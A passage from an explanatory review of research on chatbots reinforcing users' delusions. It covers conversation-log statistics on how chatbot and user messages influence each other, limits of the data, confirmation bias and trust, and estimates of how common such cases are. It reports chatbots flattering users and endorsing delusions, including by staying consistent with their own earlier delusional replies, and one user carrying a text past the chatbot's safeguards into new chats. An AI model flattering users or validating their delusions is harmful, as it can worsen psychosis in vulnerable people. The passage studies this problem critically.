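| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 1.09 |

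If a typical participant's conversation has contained no delusional messages so far, the chatbot's next message has an estimated 7% chance of endorsing a delusion, which rises to about 21% if the user has just endorsed one. The user's next message has about a 5% chance, which rises to 8% if the chatbot has just endorsed one. Users had a strong effect on chatbots, but it almost vanished within three turns. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker and took slightly longer to fade.

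The last column measures how much influence had built up, on average, by the time each message was written. By this measure, the chatbots influenced the users more than the users influenced them, although the difference could be due to chance. The chatbots' influence was greater because they produced more than twice as many delusional messages. A single delusional message from a user had a larger direct effect on the chatbot, summed over all later messages, than one from a chatbot had on the user (about 1.6 against 0.9 in log-odds).

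The chatbots' own earlier messages had by far the largest average influence, roughly tripling the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. A model receives its own earlier replies along with the user's messages, so it may keep its new replies consistent with the old ones. This differs from sycophancy because the model is matching its own earlier text rather than the user's latest view, though sycophancy could still have produced the first delusional reply. If this explanation is right, testers should check both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after giving one.

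### Prediction and cause

To test the rival view that chatbots only echo their users, Mehta and colleagues refitted their model without the chatbot's influence on the user. If that view were right, the smaller model should have predicted users' messages equally well. It predicted them worse, by a margin far too large to be chance (the likelihood-ratio statistic was 2,988, and about 8 would have been significant at the usual 5% level).

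That is strong evidence that the chatbots' messages help to predict what users write next, but the improvement was small. The probability that the model gave to what users actually wrote rose by about 0.8% per message, on average. With 180,921 user messages, even a slight improvement produces a very large test statistic. Most user messages were also easy to predict because 85% endorsed no delusion, which left less room for improvement.

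Economists call this kind of relationship Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if the first's past improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. This excludes some coincidences, since a cause has to come before its effect, but it doesn't prove causation. For example, a falling barometer helps predict a storm but doesn't cause it.

Like a barometer, a chatbot could predict a user's belief without causing it. Suppose a user already believes that his theory will overturn physics but is too modest to write it. The chatbot infers the belief from his hints and calls him a genius, and he agrees in his next message. The chatbot's message predicts his, but he held the belief before either was written. A change of subject can also make one side's messages predict the other's. When the conversation turns from dinner to the theory, both sides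 become more likely to endorse it for a while.

The labelling may also have made users' and chatbots' messages look more closely connected than they were. To decide whether a message endorsed a delusion, the language model also read the three messages before it, because a reply such as "exactly" can't be interpreted without context. But if a chatbot's extravagant message made a user's ambiguous reply look delusional, the labels would be linked even if the user's beliefs had not changed.

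Mehta and colleagues say that their results are not proof, and that an experiment manipulating the chatbot in such conversations would be unethical. Product updates might partly substitute for such an experiment. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o after an automatic upgrade. If a company replaces a model for everyone on the same day, researchers could compare users' messages just before and after, since the users didn't choose the date.

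### The sample and the labels

The participants were people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families felt it had. People whose delusions developed with little involvement from a chatbot are less likely to join a support group about AI, so the sample probably favours cases in which the chatbot played a visible part. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion. We therefore can't estimate from these data how often long conversations lead to delusions, or how often users receive the same flattery and dismiss it.

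Human raters agreed only moderately about which messages endorsed a delusion. Fleiss's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, was 0.60 for chatbots' messages and 0.53 for users'. The language model flagged 80% of the user messages that a majority of three raters judged delusional, but a third of the user messages it flagged were false positives. If the same error rates applied to the whole dataset, the true share of messages endorsing delusions would be about 13% for users and still about twice as high, 26%, for chatbots.

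Messages don't always show what a user believes, and this is harder to correct for. A user may endorse an idea in writing as part of a game, or to see how the chatbot reacts. Another may have a delusion but ask only about recipes. The labels also don't record confidence, so a message from someone who is 60% sure of a theory can count the same as one from someone who is certain. The labels therefore can't directly identify a delusional spiral.

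The half-lives are better read as measures of how long delusional talk persists within a conversation than of how long beliefs last. For users' influence on themselves, the half-life was 2.4 turns, but few people lose half of their conviction after writing two or three messages. The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, whereas a person who believes at night that her chatbot is conscious probably still believes it in the morning.

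### Trust and confirmation bias in the logs

A delusional message from a user made further delusional messages from that user more likely. Confirmation bias could explain this, but an unbiased person who holds a belief will also mention it more than once, and people tend to stay on a subject for several messages. Detecting the bias would require comparing how users react to endorsement and to disagreement, but Mehta and colleagues modelled only endorsements. They suggest studying refusals and corrections in later work.

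Individual cases offer better clues. One participant in the Stanford data asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations. This resembles a biased search, because the user was choosing a source that had already agreed, but the user may just have been attached to the character. Another participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. Confirmation bias probably did not start that delusion, since the person apparently had no such belief to confirm, but it could have helped to maintain it.

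Pierre and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's validation may amount to "confirmation bias on steroids". The phrase conflates the user's own bias with bias in the evidence. If the chatbot only agrees, the evidence is biased, and even the perfectly rational user in the simulated spirals was vulnerable to biased evidence.

Some people with psychosis may have nearly the opposite of confirmation bias. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which such people form confident beliefs from very little evidence, perhaps because they give new information too much weight relative to their existing beliefs. In the simulated vaccine conversations, someone who gave every reply twice its proper weight, whichever side it supported, would reach 99% confidence in the falsehood once misleading replies outnumbered accurate ones by six instead of 12. She would also respond more strongly to correction, so overweighting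 new information could help explain how a delusion starts but not why it becomes fixed.

Trust could explain the chatbots' influence on users, but nobody measured it during these conversations. A user might have followed the chatbot because it seemed knowledgeable, argued persuasively, or was affectionate. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more when they saw a chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious predicted the shift less well. This is consistent with people trusting the chatbot's competence, but answering general-knowledge questions is very different from talking with a supposed companion.

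Attachment can survive a loss of trust. Moore and colleagues quote a participant who accepted that the chatbot might have lied, but compared it to a friend and refused to abandon it after one fight. A delusion can also include distrust of the chatbot. In her second episode, Ms. A believed that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. A single trust rating would miss most of this, because believing what a chatbot says, feeling close to it and fearing it are different attitudes.

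### How common such cases are

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. In 28 of them, or about one in 7,700, chatbot use seemed to have made a psychotic disorder worse. This is probably an undercount, since clinicians don't always ask about chatbots or write down the answer.

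The researchers also classified the chatbot's role in each case. In 18 of the 28 cases it amplified existing symptoms, in six it became the subject of the delusion, and in three it set off new symptoms in someone previously healthy. The remaining case fitted no category. These judgements came from clinical notes, so they don't prove causation, but they suggest that chatbots more often worsen an existing illness than start one in a healthy person. Moore similarly said in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* that flattery can destabilise a user who is "primed for delusion".

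Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues conclude that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that clinicians ask more questions about what preceded a first episode than a later one. Nearly 86% of the harmful interactions appeared in the records after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but about 57% of the study period also came after the release, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of the problem were growing.

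In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be 490,000 people if it has 700 million weekly users, the figure Dohnány and colleagues give. Bergson and colleagues think the two estimates converge, but OpenAI's is about five times as high and covers chatbot users over one week, while the other covers patients over three years.

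OpenAI's figure is also sensitive to small errors. If its detector wrongly flagged 0.03% of users, those users would make up over 40% of the total. The figure also includes people who would have been ill anyway, because any group of 700 million contains many people with psychosis. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many people became ill or got worse because of ChatGPT.

Milder experiences seem to be far more common. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. Between 13% and 31% of the at-risk group agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as using it in ways that reinforced paranoid or grandiose ideas. Agreeing with such a statement doesn't mean that someone has a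 delusion, and the questionnaire doesn't diagnose psychosis.

The at-risk group was no more likely than others to have tried AI, but 22% of its AI users consulted a chatbot several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk users. Heavy use may have worsened their symptoms, or people with symptoms may have turned to chatbots for support. Buck and Maheux surveyed participants only once, so they couldn't tell whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first.
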